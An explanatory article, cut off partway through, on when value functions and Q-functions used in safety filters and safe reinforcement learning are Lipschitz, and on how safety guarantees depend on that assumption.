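# Lipschitz assumptions on learned value functions, and true Q-functions that jump, in safety analysis

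## What are value functions, Q-functions and Lipschitz bounds?

A value function assigns each state of a system a number that measures how well things can go from there. Value functions are a basic tool of control theory and of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. In safety analysis, the value function measures how close the system will come to failure. Many safety guarantees assume that this function is Lipschitz, meaning that its value cannot change faster than some fixed rate as the state changes. The assumption can fail because the true value sometimes jumps between neighbouring states.

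### States, actions and rewards

A state is a list of variables that is enough to predict how a system will behave, such as the position and speed of a car. An action is what the controller can set at each time step, such as the pressure on the brake. The dynamics are the function f that maps a state s and an action a to the next state, f(s, a). Real systems also face disturbances, such as wind, which the controller does not choose. Many treatments assume the worst-case disturbance at every step, but the definitions are easier to read without disturbances. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

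In reinforcement learning the controller also receives a reward, a single number, after each action. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, define the return as the discounted sum of the rewards still to come:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that scales down each later reward. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from starting there and following the policy. The Q-function (or action-value function) takes a state and an action and gives the expected return from taking that action in that state and following the policy afterwards. A controller can use the Q-function to compare actions without predicting the next state.

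Both functions satisfy a recursion called the Bellman equation. In the simplest case, where nothing is random, the value of a state equals the next reward plus γ times the value of the next state. Reinforcement learning algorithms repeatedly adjust an estimate until the two sides of the equation are equal.

### From a sum to a minimum

Safety analysis starts from a failure set, the states that the system must never enter, and describes it with a margin function. The margin depends only on the current state and is negative exactly when that state is in the failure set. A common choice is the signed distance to the failure set. For a robot hand that must not drop an object, *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (Chuang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.3 metres minus the object's distance from the base of the hand. All the goals in the task lie within about 0.2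 metres of the base, so a negative margin means the object has fallen.

*Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) describes the objective in safety problems as "not a sum, but a minimum (or maximum) over time". For example, suppose a robot can follow one of two three-step routes, and its margin at each step is its signed distance to an obstacle in metres, which is negative in a collision. The margins are 5, −1 and 5 on the first route and 1, 1 and 1 on the second. If the margins served as rewards, the routes would total 9 and 3, so a controller that maximised the sum would choose the route with the collision. It would make the same choice with a discount factor of 0.9, which gives totals of 8.15 and 2.71. The minimum margins are −1 and 1, so a controller that maximised the minimum would choose the safe route.

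Adding a penalty of 100 for failure to the sum of rewards would repair the example, but the size of the penalty has to suit the discount factor and the length of the task. With γ = 0.9, a collision 60 steps away lowers today's value by only about 0.18, less than a single ordinary reward of 1. A cleaner version gives −1 at failure and 0 everywhere else. The sum is then zero exactly when no failure ever happens, but a near miss gets the same reward as passing far from the obstacle. In *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) report that learning from such sparse signals tends to be slow, and that a continuous margin lets the algorithm learn from near-failures as well.

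The safety value function V(s) is the worst margin met along the future trajectory under the best available control. It has its own Bellman equation:

V(s) = min{ margin(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

The worst margin from now on is the lower of the current margin and the worst margin from the next step on, and the controller chooses the action that makes that future margin as high as possible. The matching safety Q-function is Q(s, a) = min{ margin(s), V(f(s, a)) }, and V(s) is the largest Q(s, a) over all actions a.

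A car driving towards a wall shows the difference between margin and value. Let the margin be the car's distance d from the wall, and let v be its speed and b its maximum deceleration. Its best option is to brake fully at once, which brings it to a stop over a distance of v²/(2b), so its value is V = d − v²/(2b). At 10 metres per second, with b = 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 10 metres to stop. When it is 8 metres from the wall, its margin is +8 but its value is −2.

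The safety Bellman equation has a technical defect: it can have many solutions. If no margin is lower than −M, then the constant function −M satisfies it too, although that function condemns every state. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, therefore introduced a discounted version:

V(s) = (1 − γ) margin(s) + γ min{ margin(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

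One can read γ as the probability that the episode continues for another step. For γ below 1, applying the right-hand side to any two candidate functions shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its original size. Repeated application therefore converges to a single solution, as reinforcement learning requires. However, the solution is no longer exactly the worst future margin, and approaches it only as γ approaches 1.

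### The safe set and the safety filter

If the undiscounted V is negative at a state, the system will fail from there whatever the controller does. The states where V is zero or positive form the safe set, from which some policy avoids failure for ever. The safe set is usually smaller than the set of states that are not failures. For example, the car eight metres from the wall has not crashed, but it is outside the safe set because no controller can prevent the crash. Conventions differ on whether a margin of exactly zero is a failure, and some authors, including Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, reverse all the signs.

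A value function can also describe a particular policy instead of the best one. In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) distinguish the safe set of a given policy, which contains the states from which that policy avoids failure, from the maximal safe set, which contains the states from which at least one policy does. The maximal safe set always contains the given policy's safe set. A state can therefore have a negative value under a poor policy even if another policy would avoid failure from it.

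In a reach-avoid problem, the controller must reach a target set without entering the failure set on the way. With a second function r(s) that is positive on the target, the undiscounted Bellman equation becomes V(s) = min{ margin(s), max{ r(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) } }, and a positive value means that the controller can reach the target safely. Solving the reach and avoid problems separately and combining the answers is not enough, because from some states the controller can reach the target or stay safe, but not both.

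A safety filter uses these functions to check each action a controller proposes, and replaces or adjusts the action when its safety score is too low. In the switching design, the filter computes Q for the proposed action, lets the action through if Q is above a threshold, and otherwise substitutes the action with the highest Q. Li (2026), in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, built such a filter for a walking robot, where it overrides three velocity commands and leaves the joints to the existing controller. With the exact V and a threshold of zero, the switching filter blocks only actions that would take the system out of the maximal safe set at the next step, so it interferes as little as a filter can.

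Hard switching makes a robot jitter when its controller keeps pushing against the boundary. A gentler filter picks, among the actions with high enough Q, the one closest to the proposed action. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes such a filter for a block-stacking task. It samples 200 candidate actions, discards those whose Q is not above the threshold and takes the nearest of the rest. A related design uses a control barrier function, which is a function B that is positive only on non-failure states and for which some action always keeps B(f(s, a)) at or above a fixed fraction of B(s). If the filter takes such actions, B never goes from positive to negative. Such a B is a certificate, meaning that its checkable properties imply safety whether or not it equals the true value function.

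All of these filters need V or Q, but the exact functions are rarely available. The standard method computes V on a grid of states, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables. The *Safety Filter* review puts the practical limit at about six continuous variables. Beyond that, engineers train a neural network, the critic, to approximate the function. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) describe the usual procedure in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*. For each recorded transition, the algorithm computes the right-hand side of the discounted equation using the critic's current estimate for the next state, then moves the critic's output towards the result. Because the critic is an approximation, they also raise the threshold slightly above zero to absorb errors near the boundary.

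### Continuous, Hölder and Lipschitz functions

A function is continuous if small enough changes in its input produce arbitrarily small changes in its output. Lipschitz continuity is stricter because it also limits how fast the output can change relative to the input. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) defines the Lipschitz constant as the supremum, over all pairs of inputs, of the distance between the outputs divided by the distance between the inputs. The function is Lipschitz if this number is finite. Hölder continuity is weaker, and requires the change in output to be at most a constant times the distance between the inputs raised to some power between 0 and 1.

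Three small functions show the difference. The middle columns give the ratio of output change to input change between 0 and a nearby point.

| Function | From 0 to 0.01 | From 0 to 0.0001 | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step: −1 up to x = 0, then +1 | 200 | 20,000 | Not continuous |
| Square root of x, for x ≥ 0 | 10 | 100 | Hölder with power ½, not Lipschitz |
| Straight line 3x | 3 | 3 | Lipschitz with constant 3 |

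The step function jumps at zero, so its outputs on either side differ by 2 however close the two points are. The square root is continuous, but its graph is vertical at zero, so the ratio still grows without limit.

The Lipschitz constant of a value function depends on how one measures distance between states. Measuring a car's position in centimetres instead of metres makes the constant a hundred times smaller. A Q-function also takes an action as input, and there may be no natural distance between "left" and "right". Asadi and colleagues avoid comparing different actions by requiring one constant that limits how fast the Q-function changes with the state for every action.

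A Lipschitz bound on a function is also different from a Lipschitz bound on its gradient, although writers use the word "smooth" for both. The absolute value |x| is Lipschitz with constant 1, but its gradient is not Lipschitz because the slope jumps from −1 to +1 at zero. The car's V has a Lipschitz gradient but, without a top speed, no finite Lipschitz constant. Each extra metre per second lowers V by about 2 metres at 10 metres per second and by about 8 metres at 40 metres per second, so V steepens at a steady rate and without limit as speed increases.

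Safety value functions tend to be Lipschitz but have corners, like |x|, because taking a minimum or maximum of Lipschitz functions preserves the bound but creates corners where one function takes over from the other. These corners affect filters that rely on gradients. *The Safety Filter* states that, in continuous time, V is a valid control barrier function when it is continuously differentiable, which a Lipschitz bound does not ensure.

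### Three things that can be Lipschitz

An assumption of Lipschitz continuity can apply to three different objects. These are the ingredients, meaning the dynamics, the reward or margin function, and the policy if it is fixed in advance; the true value function, which gives each state's true score and is determined by the ingredients whether or not anyone can compute it; and the critic, the network that approximates the true value function. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, distinguish these unusually carefully. They list Lipschitz dynamics and a Lipschitz margin as separate assumptions, and they use different symbols for the true value function, the solution of the Bellman equation and the learned approximation until they have proved that the first two are equal.

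Assumptions about the ingredients of a value function are often the easiest to defend. A signed distance is Lipschitz with constant 1 by construction, and the motion of a car or a drone changes gradually with its state as long as nothing collides. Such an assumption is harder to defend for a policy. Rao and colleagues note that a tiny change in Q can completely change which action scores highest. The ingredients may also be neural networks. In *When World Models Lie* (2026), the dynamics come from a world model, a network that predicts what a robot's sensors will register next, and the margin comes from a classifier trained on examples of failure. Those two networks determine a value function exactly, but it is the value function of the modeled system and may differ from that of the real robot.

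Lipschitz dynamics and margins do not guarantee a Lipschitz value function. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues assume that both are Lipschitz, but Li, Lee and colleagues (2022) point out in *Infinite-Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the resulting reach-avoid value function is discontinuous in general.

The critic, by contrast, is almost always Lipschitz because of how neural networks are built, which is unrelated to safety. Asadi and colleagues prove that chaining two Lipschitz functions gives a Lipschitz function whose constant is at most the product of theirs. An ordinary neural network is a chain of Lipschitz layers, so two layers with constants 10 and 20 give a network with a constant of at most 200. This bound depends only on the weights, so it holds even if the function the network was trained to match has a jump.

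## Why do safety guarantees assume Lipschitz continuity?

Engineers can test a controller at only finitely many states, but a safety guarantee has to cover every state that the system might enter. A Lipschitz bound closes this gap. If the true value function V has Lipschitz constant L, then for any two states x and y:

V(y) ≥ V(x) − L × (distance from x to y)

A known value at one state therefore limits how bad any nearby state can be. Many safety proofs depend on this inequality or the same one for a Q-function. The distance in each proof may be the gap between two test points, sensor error, motor error, or the difference between a familiar situation and a new one.

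### From tested points to all points

Suppose a test shows that V(x) is at least L × r. Any state within distance r of x then has a value of at least L × r − L × r = 0, so it belongs to the safe set. If every state in a region lies within r of a test point, and every test point passes, then the whole region is safe.

The number of test points needed grows quickly with the number of state variables. Suppose each state is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and the distance between two states is the largest difference in any one number (the maximum norm). If the Lipschitz constant L is 2.5 and every tested value is at least 0.1, each test point covers a radius r of 0.1/2.5 = 0.04. This is a stretch of 0.08 along each axis, so covering an axis of length 1 takes 13 points.

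| State variables | Test points needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 13² = 169 |
| 6 | 13⁶ ≈ 4.8 million |
| 12 | 13¹² ≈ 2.3 × 10¹³ |

At a million tests per second, the last row would take about 270 days. Doubling L halves the radius and raises the count from 13 to 25 points per axis, which multiplies the number of tests in 12 dimensions by about 2,600. The method also cannot certify the states closest to the edge of the safe set, because their values are below 0.1.

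An algorithm can avoid testing a regular grid. Grover, Křetínský and colleagues (2020), in *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes*, study systems with continuous states and actions in which the next state may be random. Their value function is the highest probability with which any policy reaches a target set. The algorithm stores a lower bound on this probability at each sampled state and extends the bounds to every other state s:

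lower bound at s = max over samples x of { stored bound at x − L × distance from s to x }

For example, with L = 1, a sample with a lower bound of 0.8 at distance 0.1 guarantees at least 0.7 at s. Another sample with a lower bound of 0.9 at distance 0.3 guarantees only 0.6, so the lower bound at s is 0.7. Replacing the maximum with a minimum and the minus sign with a plus sign gives the formula for upper bounds. The algorithm can stop at any time and report an interval that contains the true probability. Grover and colleagues suggest concentrating samples on states the system is likely to visit and using a smaller constant in regions where the value changes slowly. Both reduce computation on easy problems, but neither removes the exponential growth in the worst case.

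Learning algorithms that rely on the same inequality also have guarantees that weaken as the dimension grows. *Adaptive Discretization for Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces* (Sinclair, Banerjee and Yu, 2019) assumes that the optimal Q-function is Lipschitz. Its algorithm divides the space of states and actions into cells, and splits a cell when the learner visits it often or when its estimated value is high. Regret is the total reward lost over K attempts at the task compared with an optimal policy. Apart from logarithmic factors and the length of each attempt, the paper's bound on regret grows as K to the power (d + 1)/(d + 2), where d is the dimension of the space of states and actions. The bound on average loss per attempt therefore falls only as K to the power −1/(d + 2). Halving it takes 16 times as many attempts when d is 2, 256 times as many when d is 6, and 16,384 times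 as many when d is 12.

### Errors in sensing

A controller usually knows the state only approximately. If the value function has Lipschitz constant L and the estimated state is within a distance e of the true state, the value at the true state is at least the value at the estimate minus L × e. A safety filter can therefore allow for the worst sensing error by raising its threshold by L × e.

For the braking car from the previous section, the value is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. If the car has the same brakes and its speed never exceeds 20 metres per second, an extra metre per second lowers the value by at most 4 metres. Suppose the distance sensor is accurate to 1 metre and the speedometer to half a metre per second. The true value is then at most 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 metres below the computed one, so the car can stop in time if the computed value is at least 3 metres.

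At a jump, no finite Lipschitz constant can bound how much the value changes between nearby states. Grover and colleagues give the example of a robot near a cliff. At the edge it may still have a good chance of reaching its target, but one small step to the side reduces that chance to zero. They note that a modeller could replace the cliff with a steep slope, but the Lipschitz constant, though finite, would be so large that each sample would give a useful bound only very close to it. If the positions of the cliffs are known, the algorithm can instead divide the states into regions and apply the Lipschitz bound only within each region. This works for planning on a map but is less useful for a robot that has to find its own position, because near the edge a small position error could assign it to the wrong region.

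### Errors in actions

Controllers also act imperfectly. Behavioural cloning, for example, trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions. *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* (Maran, Metelli and Restelli, 2022) bounds how much worse the copy can perform when its actions are close to the expert's but not identical.

Their proof has two steps, which are easiest to follow when neither policy is random. Let J be the expected discounted return of a policy, and let Q be the Q-function of the imitator. A standard result called the performance difference lemma says:

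J(expert) − J(imitator) = 1/(1 − γ) × average of { Q(s, expert's action) − Q(s, imitator's action) }

The average runs over the states that the expert visits, with later visits counting for less. The difference in braces is what the imitator would gain if the expert chose one action for it and then handed back control. If Q has Lipschitz constant L_Q, this difference is at most L_Q times the distance between the two actions. Therefore:

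J(expert) − J(imitator) ≤ L_Q/(1 − γ) × average distance between the two policies' actions

With L_Q = 2, γ = 0.99 and an average distance of 0.01, the imitator loses at most 2 units of return. For random policies, the bound replaces the distance between actions with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution of actions into the other. The proof only requires Q to be Lipschitz in the action at each fixed state, so it still holds if Q jumps from state to state.

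Without an assumption such as Lipschitz continuity, closeness between actions guarantees very little. An earlier bound by Xu, Li and Yu uses total variation, which measures how much probability two distributions assign differently and ignores how far apart the actions are. Maran and colleagues point out that total variation takes its maximum value of 1 for two deterministic policies that choose slightly different actions in every state. In that case, with rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the earlier bound is 20,000, although no two policies can differ in return by more than 200.

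Lipschitz dynamics, rewards and policies do not guarantee that the new bound holds. Maran and colleagues construct a system with all three in which, for any constant C, some imitator loses at least C times its average distance from the expert. They also prove a weaker bound for Q-functions that are only Hölder continuous, in which the action distance is raised to a power α below 1. If α is ½, reducing that distance a hundredfold tightens the bound only tenfold.

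The imitation bound concerns a discounted sum of rewards, so it does not by itself rule out a rare collision. With a reward of −1 at failure and 0 elsewhere, it would bound the added discounted risk of failure. However, that reward jumps at the edge of the failure set, so L_Q may no longer be finite.

The argument is more direct with a safety Q-function. If a motor can miss the commanded action by at most δ, and L_Q is the Lipschitz constant of Q in the action, then any command with a Q-value of at least L_Q × δ keeps the next state in the safe set. This guarantee covers only one step, because the next state may lie exactly on the boundary, where another error could push it out of the set. To guarantee safety at every later step, the definition of V must include the motor error among the disturbances.

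### Learning without a disaster

A learner that explores by trial and error has to judge actions before trying them, which is hardest when mistakes are permanent. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one untried action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. The learner has no way to know which is which, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result. A Lipschitz assumption helps because it lets the learner draw conclusions about an untried case from similar ones.

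Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, use it to let a robot explore unknown terrain. Each state has an unknown safety score that must stay above a threshold h, and the robot can take noisy measurements of the score only where it goes. The algorithm, SafeMDP, fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and an uncertainty for every state. From this it computes a lower confidence bound on the score at each state already classified as safe. It then classifies a new state s as meeting the threshold if some safe state s′ satisfies:

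lower bound at s′ − L × distance from s to s′ ≥ h

For example, if the lower bound at one state is 0.5 above the threshold and L is 0.1 per metre, every state within 5 metres also meets the threshold. The robot enters one of these states only if it can get there and back through states that meet the threshold.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a chosen high probability, the robot never enters an unsafe state and eventually finds all the ground it could safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. Besides a known L, the proof requires a safe starting set, known, deterministic transitions, and a limit on how irregular the safety score is under the statistical model. They state that safe exploration is impossible without prior knowledge of the safety score, and give a discontinuous score as an example. If the score can drop abruptly, safe measurements next to a state don't show whether that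 state is safe.

Turchetta and colleagues assume Lipschitz continuity for a score of the current state, much like a margin function, rather than for a safety value function. Their algorithm accounts for the future by searching for a return path, which is possible because the transitions are known. In a simulation on a map of Mars, a rover had to explore an area of 120 by 70 metres without climbing slopes that were too steep. A version that checked the slopes but not the way back soon got stuck, while the full algorithm explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe action. The experiment is stronger evidence for the return-path search than for the Lipschitz rule, because Turchetta and colleagues followed earlier advice and classified states as safe directly from the statistical model's confidence intervals. They used the Lipschitz constant L only to choose which measurements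 might enlarge the safe area.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can also ask for help. At each step, the agent faces a situation and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. An action's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The agent never observes the payoffs, and it should need the mentor less and less often.

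The central assumption is called local generalization. Write μ(x, a) for the payoff of action a in situation x, and m(x) for the mentor's action there. The assumption is that, for some constant L and all situations x and x′:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance from x to x′

An action that the mentor chose in a similar situation is almost as good as the one they would choose now. If the mentor always chooses the best action and the payoffs are Lipschitz with constant L, this holds with constant 2L. At x′, the mentor's choice m(x′) is at least as good as m(x). Moving from x′ to x lowers the payoff of m(x′) by at most L times the distance between the two situations and raises the payoff of m(x) by at most the same amount, so m(x′) is worse than m(x) at x by at most 2L times the distance.

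Local generalization can hold even when payoffs jump, because it compares two actions in the same situation. For example, the chance of a crash may rise abruptly where a road turns to ice, but the assumption still holds there if the mentor would brake equally gently on both sides of the boundary.

Lipschitz payoffs alone do not ensure that the agent avoids catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues divide the interval from 0 to 1 into many short sections and choose the correct action in each section independently. The wrong action has the same payoff as the correct one at the edges of a section and a slightly lower payoff in the middle, so the payoffs are Lipschitz. Suppose the Lipschitz constant L is 1, there are 10,000 sections, and the agent faces a million random situations but can ask only 1,000 questions. The agent never asks about at least 90% of the sections and can only guess in them. It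 makes about 450,000 mistakes, each of which lowers the payoff by 1/40,000 on average. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to avoid it.

The agent succeeds if the mentor's policy is also simple enough that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn it if mistakes were not catastrophic. The agent follows such an algorithm by default, but asks for help when the proposed action has no nearby precedent among the mentor's answers. The learning algorithm keeps mistakes rare, and local generalization limits the harm from each one. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor then goes to zero as the run gets longer, as does the share of steps on which it asks for help. The bound on the extra risk shrinks slowly in high dimensions. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving it takes a run 32 times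 as long with 2 input variables and 8,192 times as long with 6.

Without local generalization, a simple policy is not enough to guarantee safety either. In another construction, the mentor takes one action inside a short interval and another action everywhere else, and any departure from the mentor's choice always causes catastrophe, so an action's payoff jumps between 1 and 0 at the ends of the interval. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause catastrophe if the run is long enough.

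The 2025 follow-up keeps the local generalization assumption and extends the positive result to systems where actions permanently affect later states and the agent must earn reward as well as stay safe. The agent's average shortfall in reward per step compared with the mentor and the rate at which it asks questions both go to zero, but the regret bound again depends exponentially on the number of dimensions.

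### Assuming Lipschitz ingredients or a Lipschitz value

A proof can assume that the value function is Lipschitz, or derive this from Lipschitz assumptions on parts of the problem, such as costs and transitions. Zhu and Yu (2026) derive it in *Residuals-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They train a controller on a model of the dynamics learned from recorded data, and need to bound how much errors in the model can distort the Q-function. They assume that the costs and transitions are Lipschitz and that the discount factor γ is small enough relative to the Lipschitz constant of the transitions, and prove that the optimal Q-function is then Lipschitz with some constant L. If the model's predicted next state is off by at most e, the value of that state is off by at most L × e, and the error in Q accumulated over all later steps is at most γ/(1 − γ) × L × e.

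Grover and colleagues assume that the value function is Lipschitz, and show that this is weaker than assuming Lipschitz transitions. In their setting, Lipschitz transitions mean that a small change in the state or action shifts only a little probability between next states. Because the value is a probability between 0 and 1, its expectation at the next step also changes only slightly. The value function is therefore Lipschitz, provided the available actions do not change abruptly between nearby states.

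The converse is false. Suppose states and actions are both numbers between 0 and 1, and the target is state 1. If the action is larger than the state, the system moves to 1. If the action is smaller, the system moves to 0, and if the two are equal, it stays where it is. The transitions are discontinuous, because with an action of 0.5, a state just below 0.5 leads to 1 and a state just above 0.5 leads to 0. Yet action 1 leads to the target from every other state, so the value is 1 everywhere. The Q-function is also 1 everywhere, because the controller can always correct a poor action at the next step.

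This example depends on being able to recover from state 0. If state 0 were a trap, the value would still be 1 at every other state, but the Q-function would jump from 1 to 0 as the action fell from just above the state to just below it. A filter that compared actions would then encounter a jump at each of those states, even though the value function was constant there.

The weaker assumption, that the value function is Lipschitz, is harder to check because the value function is unknown before the analysis. Grover and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is restrictive and that standard systems often violate it. Their algorithm also needs the Lipschitz constant as an input, from expert knowledge or a separate calculation.

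### Why samples cannot bound an unknown constant

The steepest slope between any two samples of the value function is a lower bound on L, since the true constant is at least as large as any observed slope. No number of samples can give an upper bound, because the function can always change more steeply between them.

Grover and colleagues demonstrate this with a system whose value function repeats at regular intervals. For example, suppose that samples at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 all have the value 1. The function may be constant, with L = 0, a zigzag that falls to 0 halfway between neighbouring samples, with L = 8, or a zigzag ten times as fine, with L = 80. All three fit the samples, but under both zigzags some states have no chance of reaching the target. More samples would rule out these zigzags but not finer ones.

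An upper bound on L, the Lipschitz constant of the true Q-function, has to come from knowledge about the system, such as a limit on how fast its dynamics can change. The Lipschitz constant of a trained critic can't supply this bound because it describes only the network.

Some methods need L to exist but don't need its value. According to Grover and colleagues, several earlier algorithms keep refining their calculations until they pass the level of detail that the unknown constant requires. Their results converge to the true value, but the user cannot tell how large the error is at any given time. The agent that asks a mentor for help also runs without knowing L, but its bound on the extra risk of catastrophe is proportional to L, so without the constant nobody can calculate how safe the agent is after a given number of steps.

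## When is the true value function Lipschitz, and when only continuous?

For discounted sums of rewards, a standard theorem gives a Lipschitz constant for the value function in terms of the rewards, the dynamics and the discount factor. It applies only if discounting shrinks later rewards faster than the dynamics drive neighbouring states apart. Otherwise the value function can be infinitely steep, although it is still continuous under fairly mild assumptions.

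### Following two nearby trajectories

Suppose that nothing is random, and that two copies of a system start a distance d apart and take the same actions. If the dynamics have Lipschitz constant L_p, each step multiplies the gap between the copies by at most L_p, so after t steps the gap is at most L_pᵗ × d. If the reward has Lipschitz constant L_r, the two rewards at step t differ by at most L_r × L_pᵗ × d, and discounting multiplies this difference by γᵗ. The two returns therefore differ by at most:

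L_r × d × (1 + γL_p + (γL_p)² + …) = L_r/(1 − γL_p) × d

The series has a finite sum only if γL_p is below 1. With γ = 0.9 and L_r = 1, the Lipschitz constant is about 18 for L_p = 1.05 and 100 for L_p = 1.1. For L_p = 1.12 the theorem gives no bound.

The optimal value function has the same constant, because the controller can use the best action sequence from one state when starting from the other and lose at most the amount above. If L_p and L_r also limit the effect of changing the action, the constant holds for the optimal Q-function too. *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (2026) extends the result to random dynamics by working one step at a time and using L_p to limit the Wasserstein distance between next-state distributions. If the value function has constant K, the Q-function has constant L_r + γL_pK. Taking the maximum over actions preserves this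 constant, so K = L_r + γL_pK, which again gives K = L_r/(1 − γL_p).

The value function can be locally Lipschitz even when the optimal policy is discontinuous. In some control problems, the best action switches abruptly between two extremes, such as full throttle and full brake. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) constructs test problems of this kind with known value functions. These functions have a kink where the best action switches, but they are still locally Lipschitz.

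### The condition for a fixed policy

The condition is stricter for the value of a given policy, because two copies in different states now take different actions. If the policy has Lipschitz constant L_π, states a distance d apart lead to actions up to L_π × d apart, so one step can multiply the distance between the states by L_p(1 + L_π). *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro, 2021) gives both conditions: γL_p < 1 for the optimal Q-function and γL_p(1 + L_π) < 1 for the Q-function of a policy. Under the second condition, the policy's Q-function has Lipschitz constant L_r/(1 − γL_p(1 + L_π)).

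Maran and colleagues call the second condition "very demanding and often unrealistic". It requires a discount factor γ well below 1, an L_p below 1 or an L_π close to 0. In practice, γ is usually close to 1. An L_p below 1 would mean that any two states converge exponentially whenever the controller takes the same actions in both. A policy with L_π close to 0 barely reacts to the state, so it has little control over the system. Le Lan and colleagues also prove that, on a connected state space, a deterministic, continuous policy with a finite list of actions must choose the same action everywhere. A controller that switches between "brake" and "coast" on such a space therefore has no finite L_π.

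The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and often too conservative. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses separate constants for the effects of the state and the action on the next state. Suppose the next state is s + 0.02a, where a is a velocity command and each step lasts 0.02 seconds, and let L_π be 5. With a single constant L_p = 1, the condition fails at γ = 0.9 because the product is 0.9 × 1 × (1 + 5) = 5.4, far above 1. With separate constants of 1 and 0.02, the product is 0.9 × (1 + 5 × 0.02) = 0.99, so the condition holds. At γ = 0.99, the product rises to 1.089 and the condition fails even with separate constants.

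Even separate constants don't account for the direction of the controller's corrections. If the policy in this example is a = −5s, which steers towards 0, the next state is 0.9s and the gap between any two trajectories shrinks at every step. The closed loop (the dynamics and policy together) has a Lipschitz constant L of 0.9. By the two-trajectory argument, the value function then has a Lipschitz constant of L_r/(1 − γL), or about 9.2 at γ = 0.99 with L_r = 1.

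A closed loop is incrementally stable if the gap between any two nearby trajectories stays small and eventually fades, and small disturbances to the actions have small effects. *A Test-Function Approach to Incremental Stability* (Pfrommer, Simchowitz and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a Lipschitz policy produces such a closed loop exactly when its value functions and Q-functions satisfy uniform Hölder bounds across a rich class of rewards and all discount schedules with a finite total weight. The class must be rich enough to distinguish any two states. A single smooth value function is weak evidence of stability, since a constant reward gives a constant value function under any dynamics.

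### When gaps grow faster than discounting shrinks them

Maran and colleagues illustrate how the theorem fails with a system that has one action and states between −1 and 1. Each step multiplies the state by 1.15 and clips the result to that range, and the reward equals the state. If the system starts at exactly 0, it stays there. From any other start, it eventually reaches the nearer end of the range.

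At γ = 0.75, the product γL_p is 0.8625. The value function is steepest at 0, where its slope is 1/(1 − 0.8625), or about 7.27. This equals the theorem's constant, so no smaller constant would be correct. At γ = 0.9, the product is 1.035 and the slope at 0 is unbounded. The function's average slope is about 91 between 0 and 0.01, 344 between 0 and 0.0001, and 1,130 between 0 and 0.000001.

*Lipschitz Regularity in Wasserstein Robust Stochastic Optimal Control* (Wang and Blanchet, 2026) shows by example that the value function can fail to be Lipschitz even when the reward and the dynamics are Lipschitz. In one case of the example, the state x is between 0 and 1, the next state is the smaller of 2x and 1, and the discount factor γ is 1/√2. The reward is 0 for x up to ½ and √x − 1/√2 above that. The value function is √x, whose slope at 0 is infinite. For x up to ½, the Bellman equation holds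 because √x = (1/√2) × √(2x). The state space is bounded and the example has no randomness or choice of actions, so Wang and Blanchet attribute the failure to the expansion in the dynamics.

They also prove that planning for errors in the model can restore the Lipschitz property. Suppose that at each step an adversary may shift the next-state distribution by a Wasserstein distance of up to δ, and the controller maximises its worst-case return. If the rewards and dynamics are Lipschitz and their growth is limited, the resulting value function is Lipschitz on every bounded region, with a constant that grows at most in proportion to 1/δ as δ shrinks. But this is the value function of a more pessimistic problem, not of the original system. The method also depends on how model error is measured. If the limit is instead on KL divergence, another common measure of how distributions differ, the adversary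 cannot alter deterministic transitions, and the example keeps its infinite slope.

### Hölder continuity

Harder and Peitz (2024), in *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning*, determine how steep the value function of a fixed policy can become. They assume that no two states are further apart than some distance D. Two trajectories that start a distance d apart can then diverge only until the gap reaches D, which takes at least ln(D/d)/ln L steps if the closed loop has a Lipschitz constant L above 1. By then, discounting has multiplied the rewards by:

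γ^(ln(D/d)/ln L) = (d/D)^β, where β = ln(1/γ)/ln L

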